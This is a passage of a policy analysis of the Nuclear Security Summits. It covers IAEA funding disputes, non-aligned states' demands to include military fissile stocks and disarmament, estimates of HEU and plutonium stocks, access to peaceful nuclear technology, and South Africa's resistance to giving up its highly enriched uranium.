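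Few states wanted the IAEA to inspect states' nuclear security. The summits' organisers did not ask for this either, and the United States repeatedly said that the agency's security work covered only civilian material. Members disagreed about how far the agency should go in writing security guidance, encouraging states to follow it and spending shared money on the work.

### Who pays for security

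The IAEA has two main sources of money. All members pay into the regular budget according to a scale that the General Conference sets. Governments can also make voluntary contributions to separate funds, including the Nuclear Security Fund, which the Board created in March 2002 together with the first security plan.

Nuclear security had a small share of the IAEA's regular budget for 2011, the first that members adopted after the Washington summit. The figures cover running costs and come from the IAEA resolutions of September 2010, which assumed an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

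| Programme | 2011 regular budget (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Verification, mainly safeguards | 123.1 |
| Policy, management and administration | 78.1 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 37.1 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 32.3 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 31.0 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 18.8 |
| Total | 320.4 |

Safety and security together received less than a tenth of the total. Findlay described security in 2014 as the least well resourced of the agency's main programmes, although its staff and budget had grown steadily since 2001.

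The agency's technical cooperation programme helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming, water management and energy. The regular budget pays to manage the programme, but much of the money for projects comes from another voluntary fund, which had a target of $86 million for 2011. In 2009, 125 countries and territories needed this help. The General Conference noted that a significant number of approved projects still had no funding.

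The developing countries' position on paying for security has changed little since then. When the agency consulted its members in April 2025 on a security plan for 2026–2029, the Group of 77 (2025) and China recognised the agency's "central role" but insisted that member states determine its priorities and the scope of its work. They said security must not hamper peaceful nuclear cooperation or undermine the priorities of technical cooperation. They also wanted security work to continue to be funded "only by extrabudgetary voluntary resources", which would keep it out of the regular budget.

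The wording on technical cooperation is almost the same as in the General Conference resolution of 2010, so this view cannot be just a grievance left over from the summits. Brazil and several other summit participants belong to the Group. But the word "continue" is misleading, because some of the regular budget was already going to security in 2010, when Canada told the General Conference that it supported an increase.

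A developing state could reasonably hold this view. Suppose a country has no power reactor and no HEU, but wants the agency's help to set up a cancer clinic. If security is funded from a limited regular budget, there may be less money for the programmes that the country uses. Guatemala's delegate raised this objection in 2016, saying that a proposed reference to funding would mean taking resources from other programmes. The governments most worried about nuclear terrorism also tend to be rich enough to pay for preventing it. If a project to train radiotherapists has to wait for donations, it is hard to explain to that country why security should have guaranteed funding.

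The demand that members set the scope has a similar logic, since voluntary guidance can gradually become something every state must follow. Governments had some reason to fear such a change. Findlay, who was sympathetic to the agency, recommended turning its security guidelines into "standards", which he thought would imply a minimum that states should meet.

These arguments have good replies. Canada's delegate said in 2016 that nuclear security underpinned peaceful uses, and a serious theft or attack would probably make it harder for any country to start a nuclear programme. Members could also increase the regular budget without cutting anything else, if they agreed to pay more.

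Relying on donations makes it hard for the agency to commit to long-term work. In the 2010 resolution, members asked it to carry out its security tasks "subject to the availability of resources". According to Findlay, the suspicion that nuclear security was a purely Western concern had also discouraged the agency from asking for more regular funding.

Voluntary funding also weakens the members' control, which the Group of 77 wants to protect. Every member has a vote on the regular budget, but each donor to the Nuclear Security Fund decides whether to give and how much. The agency's security work therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of wealthy governments, many of which attended the summits. The Group may think protecting technical cooperation is worth some loss of control, but this arrangement is hard to reconcile with the demand that all members set the priorities.

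### Could the agency have taken over?

In February 2014 Findlay, an academic who studies the IAEA, considered whether the agency could take over the summits' work after 2016. In his view, a selective group gains efficiency and effectiveness but has less legitimacy than an organisation open to all states.

His own evidence suggests that selectivity helped the summits less than this implies. In Seoul the leaders urged states "in a position to do so" to speed up approval of the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention, aiming to bring it into force by 2014. Ministers at the IAEA's 2013 conference encouraged efforts to bring it into force "at the earliest possible date". The leaders' version had a target year, but neither text committed any particular state to act. Keeping out likely troublemakers also helped less than the Americans had hoped. Russia, a summit participant, was the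 most difficult delegation at the 2013 conference, while Iran mainly complained about not being invited to the summits.

The summits' greatest advantage was American pressure. Findlay thinks only the United States could have arranged for Ukraine to send its HEU to Russia, and he doubts that the agency's staff could make governments keep their promises in the same way. But he warns against exaggerating this power. Washington could not persuade Canada, a close ally, to pledge a quick end to its use of HEU to produce medical isotopes.

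Other parts of the process looked easier to transfer. The agency could use the network of sherpas to prepare its own conferences and could invite governments to announce pledges there. It already asked members to say in advance what help they could offer after a nuclear accident. Findlay also proposed a public register of security commitments. The summits had no official way to check whether governments kept their promises, so researchers and non-governmental organisations did most of the monitoring. The agency's website already reported progress on its post-Fukushima safety plan, and Findlay thought the agency could do the same for security "if it dared".

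Amano was not eager for the IAEA to take over from the summits. Asked about this at a conference in April 2013, he replied that it was up to the summit participants to assign the agency any functions. Findlay concluded that Amano did not think his member states had given him a mandate to prepare for the role. The participants were equally vague. The Dutch official in charge of preparing the Hague summit said that not every part of the process would fit in the IAEA, but was not sure what was missing. The summits had no staff or funds to hand over.

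Findlay accepted that a summit could not instruct the agency, but argued that the participants, all IAEA members, could together use the Board or the General Conference to ensure that it took on the work. This seems too optimistic. The participants made up only a third of the membership, disagreed about the agency's role, and could not even get a sentence about the summits into a resolution without it being contested.

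He advised against copying the summits. He wanted members to recognise the agency as the main forum for nuclear security and to adopt the summits' more useful methods, but only after they gave it more money and staff. The leaders accepted part of this in 2016. They supported regular high-level conferences at the agency and said they wanted to bring "the broader community of States" into their network of officials.

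### Which version of the charge survives?

The summits do not appear to have taken work away from the IAEA. The participants created no rival organisation, and the agency continued to write the guidance, run the training and organise the peer reviews. Its nuclear security work grew during the summit years.

The complaint about steering is much stronger. Outsiders could help carry out the 2010 work plan but could not help write it. Amano's answer in 2013 is even stronger evidence, because it showed the head of an agency with 159 members waiting for a group of 53 to decide what the agency should take over from the summits.

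This complaint also has limits. Governments often agree on a position before they go to Vienna, as the Group of 77 regularly does. Anything the summit participants wanted from the agency still had to pass through its Board or General Conference, where states excluded from the summits could weaken it or attach conditions, even though they had no say in the first draft.

Starting the process at the IAEA would not necessarily have made the agency stronger. Many members wanted it to be the forum for nuclear security but resisted firmer guidance and guaranteed funding. If the American president had taken the same proposals to the agency's General Conference in 2010, he would probably have obtained a more legitimate text but fewer commitments.

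## Why did some states want disarmament on the agenda?

Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa attended all four summits, so their own objection was to the subject rather than the guest list. In their view, the leaders were worrying about the smaller part of the world's bomb material, while the states with nuclear weapons kept the larger part out of the discussion.

Brazil raised this objection in two gift baskets, both called "In larger security". Michel Temer, then Brazil's vice-president, presented the first at The Hague in 2014. In his speech, republished as *Brazil on Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), he told the other leaders that atomic bombs posed a greater risk to humanity than civilian nuclear facilities, and that all military stocks were outside multilateral control. Brazil and 15 other states issued the second gift basket at the last summit, in 2016.

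### The argument of the joint statements

The 2016 text, the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), covers a good deal of ground, including the stalled treaty to ban nuclear tests and the failure of the 2015 NPT review conference. Its central argument has five steps:

1. States are responsible for securing all their nuclear material, including the material in weapons.
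2. Peaceful programmes have a "relatively small quantity" of this material, while weapons programmes have "vast quantities".
3. Governments therefore cannot strengthen nuclear security if they work only on the peaceful part, as the summits mostly did.
4. As long as nuclear weapons and weapons material exist, terrorists might get hold of them.
5. Only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use.

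The signatories concluded that nuclear security had to advance together with disarmament and non-proliferation.

This argument contains two different demands. The quantity of military material is a reason to guard it better and to tell other countries more about how it is guarded, which a government can accept without wanting to abolish nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, for example, called for more attention to military material before it hosted the 2014 summit, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015). Yet it belongs to NATO, which relies on nuclear weapons for its defence. Officials from summit countries, industry leaders and outside experts convened by NTI also agreed, as their first principle, that a global nuclear security system should cover military material too.

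The demand for abolition also depends on the claim that guards sometimes fail. They do, but that is equally true at a university laboratory with a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the signatories did not propose abolishing laboratories. The signatories presumably thought that nuclear weapons had no benefit that could justify the risk. Many governments agree, but the nuclear-armed states at the summits did not.

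### Who signed, and what changed

Fourteen states signed both versions: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa and Vietnam. Ukraine signed only in 2014, and Nigeria and Thailand only in 2016.

Most of the 2016 signatories were non-aligned, but they did not speak for the Non-Aligned Movement. Eleven of the 16 were members, four were observers, and New Zealand was neither. Eight members that took part in the last summit did not sign: Azerbaijan, Gabon, India, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India and Pakistan had an obvious reason not to sign, since both were producing material for weapons.

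Several signatories could speak about disarmament from experience. South Africa had dismantled the nuclear weapons it built, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The 2014 version was the more practical of the two, and a nuclear-armed state could have carried out much of it without giving up any warheads. As Cann and colleagues summarise it, the signatories wanted comprehensive protection of all nuclear material, including military stocks. They also wanted states with nuclear weapons to report regularly on how secure their arsenals were, and to set up a mechanism for sharing such information.

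By 2016 the emphasis had moved towards elimination. The signatories claimed a right to demand "decisive steps to secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate" arsenals and stocks of weapon-grade material. They criticised deterrence doctrines and plans to modernise weapons, and they wanted future work to leave room for a legally binding ban. The change probably reflects two years of frustration, especially at the NPT conference. It also made the text easier for nuclear-armed states to ignore, because a government that might have considered a reporting system could dismiss a call for abolition as unrealistic.

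### How much of the material is military?

Three days after the last summit closed, Martin Malin, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, wrote in the Belfer Center's *The gift of reminding everyone that disarmament still matters* that armed forces held nearly 85% of the world's 2,000 tonnes of HEU and separated plutonium, which was the usual figure. That share is about 1,700 tonnes, leaving about 300 tonnes in civilian hands.

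The summits' visible results were small compared with these totals. The United States removed more than 400 kg of HEU and plutonium from civilian programmes worldwide between the first two summits, and diluted another 700 kg of HEU, according to Frontline's *Summit fatigue* (2012). Together, these amounts were about 1.1 tonnes, or 0.4% of the civilian stock and less than 0.06% of the total. Even if later removals had raised the amount tenfold, it would still have been under 4% of the civilian stock.

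The same 1.1 tonnes looks much larger when measured in bombs. The IAEA uses about 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as the threshold at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, and 1.1 tonnes is 44 times that weight. This comparison is rough, because HEU is not all uranium-235 and the threshold for plutonium is just 8 kg. Critics of the summits could therefore cite the 1.1 tonnes to call the work trivial, while defenders could cite it to say that the work had put dozens of potential bombs out of reach.

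Malin's total was a little high. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated these stocks at about 1,345 tonnes of HEU and 500 tonnes of separated plutonium in January 2013, or about 1,845 tonnes in total (cited in Bowen, Cottee and colleagues, *Nuclear Security Briefing Book*, 2016). *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), also from the panel, gives the figures for the start of 2025.

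| Tonnes, start of 2025 | HEU | Separated plutonium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 | 570 |
| All | 1,240 | 570 | 1,810 |
| Share in weapons or available for them | 89% | 25% | 69% |

The 69% in the table is lower than Malin's 85% mainly because Malin counted everything that armed forces held, including naval fuel and retired weapons, while the panel leaves out material that a government has set aside for ships or promised not to use in weapons again.

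Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). If all the other material were military, the military share would be about 79%. So the signatories were right that most of the material was military, though the share depends on the definition and has probably fallen since they wrote. Between 2013 and 2025, the HEU stock shrank by about 105 tonnes and the separated plutonium stock grew by about 70 tonnes. Most of the extra plutonium must be civilian, because the few countries still making it for weapons have less than a tonne each.

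The United States and Britain have published official figures for their weapons material, but many of the other numbers are outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*.

The signatories described the material in peaceful use as a small quantity, which is true of highly enriched uranium but not of plutonium. Britain and France alone have declared more than 216 tonnes of civilian plutonium, far more than the world's weapons programmes have available. Inter Press Service, in its complaint about the summits' narrow scope, pointed out that much of this plutonium could be used in bombs. A full account of the neglected material would therefore have included civilian plants in rich countries as well as arsenals.

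The figures also help explain why developing states resented the summits' focus. States without nuclear weapons together own about 47 tonnes of plutonium and 4 tonnes of HEU, less than 3% of the world total. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of that plutonium, most of it kept in Britain and France. Without Japan's plutonium, about 7 tonnes of the two materials remain, or 0.4% of the total. At a summit on civilian HEU, many countries were asked to give up or convert something, but the five recognised weapon states could take part while leaving most of their material untouched.

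### What about oversight?

Brazil's second complaint was that inspection was unequal. In *National implementation of the action plan of the 2010 Review Conference* (2015), a report to the other NPT members, Brazil pointed out that the IAEA and a joint agency with Argentina both checked all of its nuclear material, while no outside inspectors checked the material in weapons programmes. Brazil said this uninspected material made up more than 85% of "all nuclear material around the world". That can't be right, since most nuclear material is natural or low-enriched uranium and spent fuel, so Brazil presumably meant the share of material that could be used in a bomb.

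The complaint is well founded. Based on the panel's figures, international inspectors or monitors covered only about 173 of the 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. The rest included 232 tonnes of the declared civilian plutonium as well as military stocks.

Safeguards inspectors do not test the fences or vet the guards, so an inspected laboratory might be easier to rob than an arsenal that no foreigner has ever seen. But a civilian site can at least have a peer review of its security, which a state is unlikely to allow at a weapons plant.

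### How far tonnage measures the danger

The weakest step in the joint statements is the inference from "most of the material" to "most of the danger". A terrorist group would need only tens of kilograms, so a store with 50 tonnes is not a thousand times as dangerous as a laboratory with 50 kg. The danger depends more on how many sites there are, how well they are guarded, whether an insider could help and how easily someone could carry the material away.

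Civilian sites look worse than military ones on some of these measures. Bowen and colleagues count more than 100 civilian research and isotope-production facilities that use HEU. Many are at universities or research institutes and may lack the protection normal at a power station. Military totals also include material inside complete warheads, which have built-in measures against unauthorised use. Bowen and colleagues found no substantiated public report of a serious attempt by terrorists to steal a warhead.

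Military sites look worse on other measures. Many store or process HEU and plutonium in bulk, as powder, liquid or metal, and Malin notes that past smuggling cases suggest such places may be vulnerable. This is partly because measurement error can hide theft. If a plant handles 25 tonnes of HEU and can measure its stock to within 0.1%, the margin of error is 25 kg, so an insider who took a little at a time might remove enough for a bomb before the loss showed up in the accounts. A reactor with a few dozen fuel elements avoids this problem because its staff can count them. Tonnage does matter in this respect, at civilian plutonium plants as well as military ones.

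Security at military sites can also fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, the Tennessee plant where the United States keeps uranium for weapons, and reached the storage building. According to the Stanley Center (2013), a guard heard noise outside at 4:30 a.m. but thought it was maintenance workers. Investigators later found faulty cameras and sensors, and so many false alarms that staff had come to accept them as normal. The United States had started the summits, so this failure gave other governments good reason to ask about its military sites.

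The record of thefts does not settle how the risks of military and civilian material compare. An IAEA database lists 16 confirmed cases of unauthorised possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1993 and 2014, mostly involving less than a kilogram. Nobody knows how many cases went undetected. The evidence supports the signatories' demand to include military material, but not the idea that this material carries 85% of the risk because it makes up 85% of the total.

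### The dispute in Seoul

Before Brazil made its first statement, South Africa and other non-aligned delegations tried to bring disarmament into the 2012 Seoul summit. The Hindu reported from the meeting that their effort had "not found many takers". CSIS blamed this argument for the late communiqué. Frontline reported that the sherpas finished the text on 23 March, three days before the leaders met.

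The result was modest. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012) reaffirmed "our shared goals of nuclear disarmament, nuclear nonproliferation" and peaceful use, which leaders had already listed in Washington in 2010. The communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2014) gave this reaffirmation a prominent place, in its first numbered paragraph, but attached no action to disarmament. Its second paragraph said the summit would focus on nuclear security.

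India opposed the push for disarmament, even though it was a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement. Its officials said nuclear security was worth pursuing even when disarmament was making little progress. This is a sensible principle, because a stolen bomb would be just as deadly whether or not the great powers were reducing their arsenals. It also suited India because its own arsenal was growing.

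Indian officials gave a further reason. They thought the summits had worked partly because the usual division between members of the NPT and outsiders did not matter there. The Hindu reports that some participants tried to bring the treaty into the process before the 2010 summit, and that the United States and others defeated the attempt.

Leaving out the NPT was probably the right tactic, because a communiqué needed the consent of India, Israel and Pakistan, and none of them would have welcomed a text that measured them against a treaty they had refused to join. But the omission deprived states such as Egypt and South Africa of their best legal argument, the weapon states' promise to disarm. It also made the summits easier for Russia and the United States, which are both parties to the NPT and have by far the largest stocks, about 126 of the 140 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available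 for them.

American officials replied that disarmament should be handled elsewhere. On the first day of the Seoul summit, Obama promised students at a local university that he would make further cuts in the American arsenal, and he also warned about terrorists. American officials were willing to negotiate a ban on producing new material for weapons, but did not think a security summit could do it.

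This answer would have been stronger if the other forums had been working. The UN Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was supposed to negotiate the production ban, was deadlocked in 2012. When the UN General Assembly set up a working group on disarmament in late 2015, the United States and the other nuclear-armed states boycotted it, Inter Press Service reported. A government that was told to raise disarmament elsewhere, and then found the nuclear-armed states absent there, could reasonably raise it at a summit of leaders.

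### Military plutonium at the summits

The summits gave some attention to military material. At the first one, the American and Russian foreign ministers signed a protocol to an older agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium that it no longer needed. The combined 68 tonnes is about sixty times the civilian material that the United States removed or diluted over the next two years. The other participants had no part in this deal, but it was the sort of step that Brazil wanted.

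The arrangement failed. Russia suspended it in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. In May 2025, the United States had ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. France has announced that it will, if necessary, make new weapons with material from those it retired in the 1990s.

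This history supports the signatories' suspicion that the weapon states would not follow through on their own. It also shows a problem with their remedy, because dismantling a warhead leaves its nuclear material behind. The number of warheads fell from more than 15,000 in 2016 to 12,187 in January 2026, according to estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. Over roughly the same period, the world's stock of HEU and plutonium fell by only about 2%. Most of the 49 tonnes of plutonium that the United States does not count as available for weapons is still in weapon components. For a time, disarmament can increase the amount of material in storage and the number of shipments between sites. Brazil and the other states did ask for the elimination of stocks as well as arsenals, but eliminating stocks is slower and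 more expensive than dismantling weapons, and the material would need a good guard force throughout.

### Which comes first?

Matthew Bunn, Malin's colleague at Harvard, reversed the signatories' argument. According to Malin, Bunn held that nuclear security supports all three parts of the NPT exchange. A nuclear terrorist attack would probably stop the growth of nuclear energy. Efforts to prevent the spread of weapons cannot succeed while HEU or plutonium is easy to steal. And a state will not give up its arsenal if it fears that an enemy could become a nuclear power overnight by stealing a weapon or the material for one.

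The last point makes security a condition of disarmament. One stolen bomb changes the military balance very little when there are thousands of warheads, but it could give its owner enormous power if there were no others. Governments therefore need to be more certain that nothing is missing as they get closer to zero.

But Bunn's argument does not justify leaving out military stocks. If disarmament depends on confidence that nobody can steal weapons material, governments need that confidence about military sites, which hold the most of it. The signatories could have accepted everything Bunn said and still asked why the summits had started with research reactors. They would still have disagreed about which should come first, since Bunn thought better security would make disarmament possible, while Brazil thought security would never be good enough without disarmament.

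Malin partly agreed with both. He thought the signatories were right to point out the gap, and he understood their resentment of weapon states that did not follow their own advice. Very little of the summits' effort had gone directly into military stocks. But enough material for hundreds of bombs remained in civilian hands, some of it poorly protected, and he did not want governments to become lax about securing it before the world had disarmed.

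He also thought the signatories should look at their own records. Kazakhstan and South Africa had worrying stocks of HEU, though Kazakhstan had promised to get rid of its stock. Nine of the 16 signatories had not joined a pledge to follow the IAEA's security recommendations. Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Africa and Thailand had not ratified the amended physical protection convention. Egypt had signed a statement regretting that the test ban treaty was not in force, although its own failure to ratify the treaty was one of the reasons.

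The signatories could reply that a country's failure to ratify a treaty does not make its claim about military stocks false. They also had not asked anyone to neglect civilian material. Brazil's *National Statement* (2016) at the last summit called for simultaneous work on security, non-proliferation and disarmament. Brazil could also point to its regulations on physical protection, which went back to 1981, and its ambassador told the IAEA in December 2016 that Brazil's Congress was considering the amendment (Biato, *Statement by H. E. Ambassador Marcel Biato*, 2016).

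Still, Malin's criticism was fair. The amendment was more than ten years old by then, and states could ratify it whatever the weapon states did. South Africa did not join until 2024. A state that talks about "all nuclear material" should include its own material. Egypt's position on the test ban is particularly hard to defend.

### The demand after the summits

Brazil had some success in Vienna. Biato was pleased that recent IAEA resolutions on nuclear security, and the ministerial declaration from the agency's 2016 conference, mentioned the link with disarmament. He also welcomed the information some states had released about how they protected weapons-grade material, and asked for more. These disclosures were close to what the 2014 statement had requested, but they were voluntary and outsiders could not check them.

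Disarmament came up again at the IAEA's nuclear security conference in May 2024. The Russian state news agency TASS (2024) reported that South Africa's ambassador, Rapulane Molekane, read a joint statement for 23 states. They wanted urgent progress on disarmament and said the risk of nuclear conflict was the highest in decades. They also said that nuclear weapons accounted for 90% of the world's highly enriched uranium, and that international norms of physical protection should apply to it.

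The 90% figure is nearly right if it counts HEU available for weapons as well as HEU already in them. It leaves out plutonium, and including it would have lowered the share to about 69%. Speaking only for South Africa, Molekane (2024), in *Icons 2024*, called the HEU in peaceful use "only a tiny fraction" of the total and said discussions of it were unbalanced.

The list of names had changed a good deal since 2016. Only eight of the 23 states had signed "In larger security": Algeria, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Africa. Jordan had attended the summits without signing. The other 14, among them Cuba, Ghana, Kenya, Libya and Namibia, had never been invited to a summit. An argument that began among summit participants had spread to these countries, although half of the original supporters, including Argentina, Mexico and New Zealand, did not put their names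 to the new text.

The 2024 conference ended without an agreed ministerial declaration (European Union, 2024). Its two presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, instead issued the *Statement by the Co-Presidents of the International Conference on Nuclear Security 2024* (IAEA, 2024), which reaffirmed disarmament as a common goal in almost the same words leaders had used in Seoul. At the NPT review conference in 2026, Brazil was still asking for a treaty on weapons material that would cover existing stockpiles as well as future production.

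## Did tighter security threaten peaceful uses of nuclear technology?

The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and several non-aligned governments feared that nuclear security would become a new reason to keep that technology from them.

Tighter security could threaten peaceful uses in three ways. A supplier might refuse to sell a reactor to a country whose guards or laws it considered inadequate. Stronger governments might press a country to give up nuclear material it already owned. Or fences, alarms and trained staff might make a technology too expensive for a poor country, even though nobody had forbidden it.

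### What Article IV promises

Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the NPT, every party has an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with articles I and II". Article I bars the weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping others make them, and Article II bars the other parties from receiving or making them.

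The second paragraph commits members to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

Neither paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mentions protection against theft. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013), a working paper for other NPT members, the Non-Aligned Movement argued that the treaty does not forbid a peaceful transfer merely because the technology is "sensitive", and requires only that the buyer accept full IAEA safeguards. On this reading, a member under safeguards may enrich its own uranium, and a supplier that demands anything more is adding to the treaty's requirements.

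Most large suppliers belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, developing states regularly complain that such controls violate the duty to facilitate exchange. The suppliers reply that common rules make trade more predictable and therefore easier.

Both sides can find support in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The right to develop nuclear energy does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor, and the phrase "fullest possible exchange" leaves sellers some discretion. But if nearly all sellers follow the same rules, a buyer refused by one may not find another, and can then make little use of its right.

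### The promise in the communiqués

The summit leaders tried to calm fears that tighter security would threaten peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In their 2010 communiqué, they supported security practices that "will not infringe upon the rights of States" to peaceful nuclear energy (US Department of Energy, 2010). Arab News called this a nod to developing countries that wanted to start civilian programmes. The leaders repeated the promise in Seoul, and in the 2016 text published by the White House, they declared that security measures "will not hamper the rights of States to develop and use nuclear energy".

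The promise covered the right to use peaceful nuclear technology but not its sale. Exporting governments decide what to sell, and one that refuses to sell a reactor can always claim that it has not infringed the buyer's rights.

### Egypt, Pakistan and conditions on sales

Egypt was not hostile to the summits at first. In January 2010 Khaled Shamaa, a foreign ministry official responsible for disarmament, told American and Dutch diplomats that he appreciated the focus on security rather than proliferation. He also wanted help for states to build their capacity and a framework flexible enough to suit different countries, according to the US Embassy in Cairo's leaked cable *Demarche Delivered On Nuclear Security Summit Sherpas* (2010).

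Three months later, in Washington, Egypt warned that "any unjustified restrictions" would damage cooperation on nuclear security itself, according to Nayan. The word "unjustified" implied that some restrictions would be acceptable, but Egypt did not say which.

Egypt's later statements show how an older complaint about nuclear restrictions came to include security. In May 2010 its foreign minister told the NPT review conference that growing interest in nuclear energy must not lead to more restrictions "under the pretext of proliferation prevention", according to Egypt's text of the speech. In December 2016 Egypt told an IAEA conference that restrictions on nuclear technology and material "under the pretext of nuclear security are unacceptable" (Badr, 2016, *Statement of the Arab Republic of Egypt*).

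Egypt had a practical interest in this question because it wanted to build its first nuclear power station. In its national statement at the 2016 summit, it described plans for four 1,200-megawatt reactors at El Dabaa and said that security procedures should "in no way put conditions on" peaceful use. It also listed a new nuclear law, better protection for its two research reactors and more staff training, partly as evidence that it could manage the project responsibly. Egypt thus rejected conditions in principle while doing much of what a cautious supplier might have asked for. Russia was willing to supply at least Egypt's largest nuclear project, and began building the first reactor in 2022.

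Pakistan tried to use its security record to argue for access to nuclear technology. At a dinner for leaders in Seoul, Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani listed his country's achievements, including equipment to detect nuclear material, a security action plan and a training centre that he offered to open to foreigners. He then asked for nuclear technology "on a non-discriminatory basis" and argued that Pakistan qualified to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2012). Pakistan had made a similar request at the 2010 summit.

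Pakistan's complaint of discrimination was largely about the better treatment of India. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from its rule against selling to countries without full safeguards, and by 2012 the United States, France and Russia supported India's bid to join the group. Pakistan had no exemption, although China was supplying it with reactors.

The Pakistani case is weak evidence that nuclear security blocked access to technology. Dawn attributed the refusals to Pakistan's perceived record on proliferation, including the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology abroad. Pakistan had also stayed out of the NPT, so it could not claim a right under Article IV. In their 2013 paper, the Non-Aligned Movement's NPT members demanded a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty, which would have included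 Pakistan even though it belonged to the Movement.

Gilani's argument was also awkward for Egypt. A government that says it should be sold reactors because its security is good accepts that poor security could be a reason to refuse. Suppliers had made this connection long before the summits. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked for physical protection of exported material in its guidelines since 1978.

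### South Africa's highly enriched uranium

The sharpest dispute over material a country already held was in South Africa. In 1990 technicians removed the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the apartheid government's nuclear bombs, melted it down and cast it into ingots. About 220 kg remained in 2015, in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria, according to *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American non-profit newsroom.

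The United States had wanted South Africa to get rid of this uranium since well before the first summit. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Fate of South Africa's Nuclear Material* (2015) describes almost two decades of disagreement. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the country's nuclear programmes until 2001, told the Center that the governments of F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had also resisted American pressure.

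Obama used the upcoming Seoul summit as an occasion to ask again. In August 2011 he wrote privately to President Jacob Zuma, proposing that South Africa turn its highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel with American help and that the two governments announce the deal at the summit, but Zuma refused.

In 2013 Obama asked for a different stock, the weapons-usable uranium in old reactor fuel. He offered about 350 kg of fresh low-enriched fuel, worth $5 million, in exchange and urged Zuma to complete the deal at the Hague summit. Zuma never accepted, and sent his foreign minister to The Hague instead of going himself.

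Zuma (2012), in *Statement by President of the Republic of South Africa HE Jacob Zuma*, told the other leaders in Seoul that his country's treaty obligations allowed it to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes "irrespective of the enrichment level". He was right about the law, because the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. He agreed that highly enriched uranium needed special precautions, but thought it unreasonable to concentrate on the small share in peaceful use.

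### The case for low-enriched uranium

The technical case for giving up highly enriched uranium (HEU) depends on uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and releases neutrons. A research reactor fuelled with HEU can produce an intense supply of neutrons from a small core. To make medical isotopes, operators put small pieces of uranium called targets into the reactor. When uranium-235 atoms in the targets split, some leave behind molybdenum-99, which decays into an isotope that hospitals use in scans.

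Lower enrichment means using more uranium for the same result. It takes about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% to supply a kilogram of uranium-235, but about 5 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%. Engineers therefore need denser fuel and targets to get a similar output, and the isotope plant has more uranium to process and store afterwards. But the site no longer has material that a terrorist group could realistically make into a bomb.

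South Africa switched from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to low-enriched uranium earlier than most countries. Creamer Media's *South Africa and Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) lists the country's SAFARI-1 reactor among the first to convert by the 2010 summit. Zuma said in Seoul that South Africa was making isotopes on a large scale with low-enriched uranium, and thanked the United States for its help. Stott and Broodryk's *South Africa not Playing a Double Nuclear Game* (2012) defends the country by pointing out that it had also returned 6.3 kg of spent HEU fuel to the United States in August 2011.

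This success weakened the practical argument for keeping the rest. American officials and experts told the Center that South Africa still used about 7.5 kg of its HEU a year to make isotopes but did not need to. At that rate the stock would have lasted nearly thirty years.

Some South Africans replied that isotopes cost more to make from low-enriched uranium. The Mail & Guardian's *Fissile hoard threatens key SA-US deal* (2015) reports their argument that South Africa therefore could not compete with Canada, which still used highly enriched uranium (HEU). The objection has merit, because a producer that converts early bears the extra cost, while competitors that wait can sell more cheaply and still benefit from the lower risk of terrorism. Canada had resisted American pressure to stop using HEU soon, so South Africa had some reason to feel that it was being asked to go first.

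South African officials gave other reasons. One senior diplomat imagined that someone might discover a new commercial use for HEU, leaving countries without any dependent on a cartel of suppliers. Abdul Minty, long the country's leading nuclear diplomat, thought the stocks outside the nuclear-weapon states were "not that important" compared with those states' arsenals. Donald Gips, the American ambassador from 2009 to 2013, recalled private complaints that Washington did not trust Africans with nuclear material.

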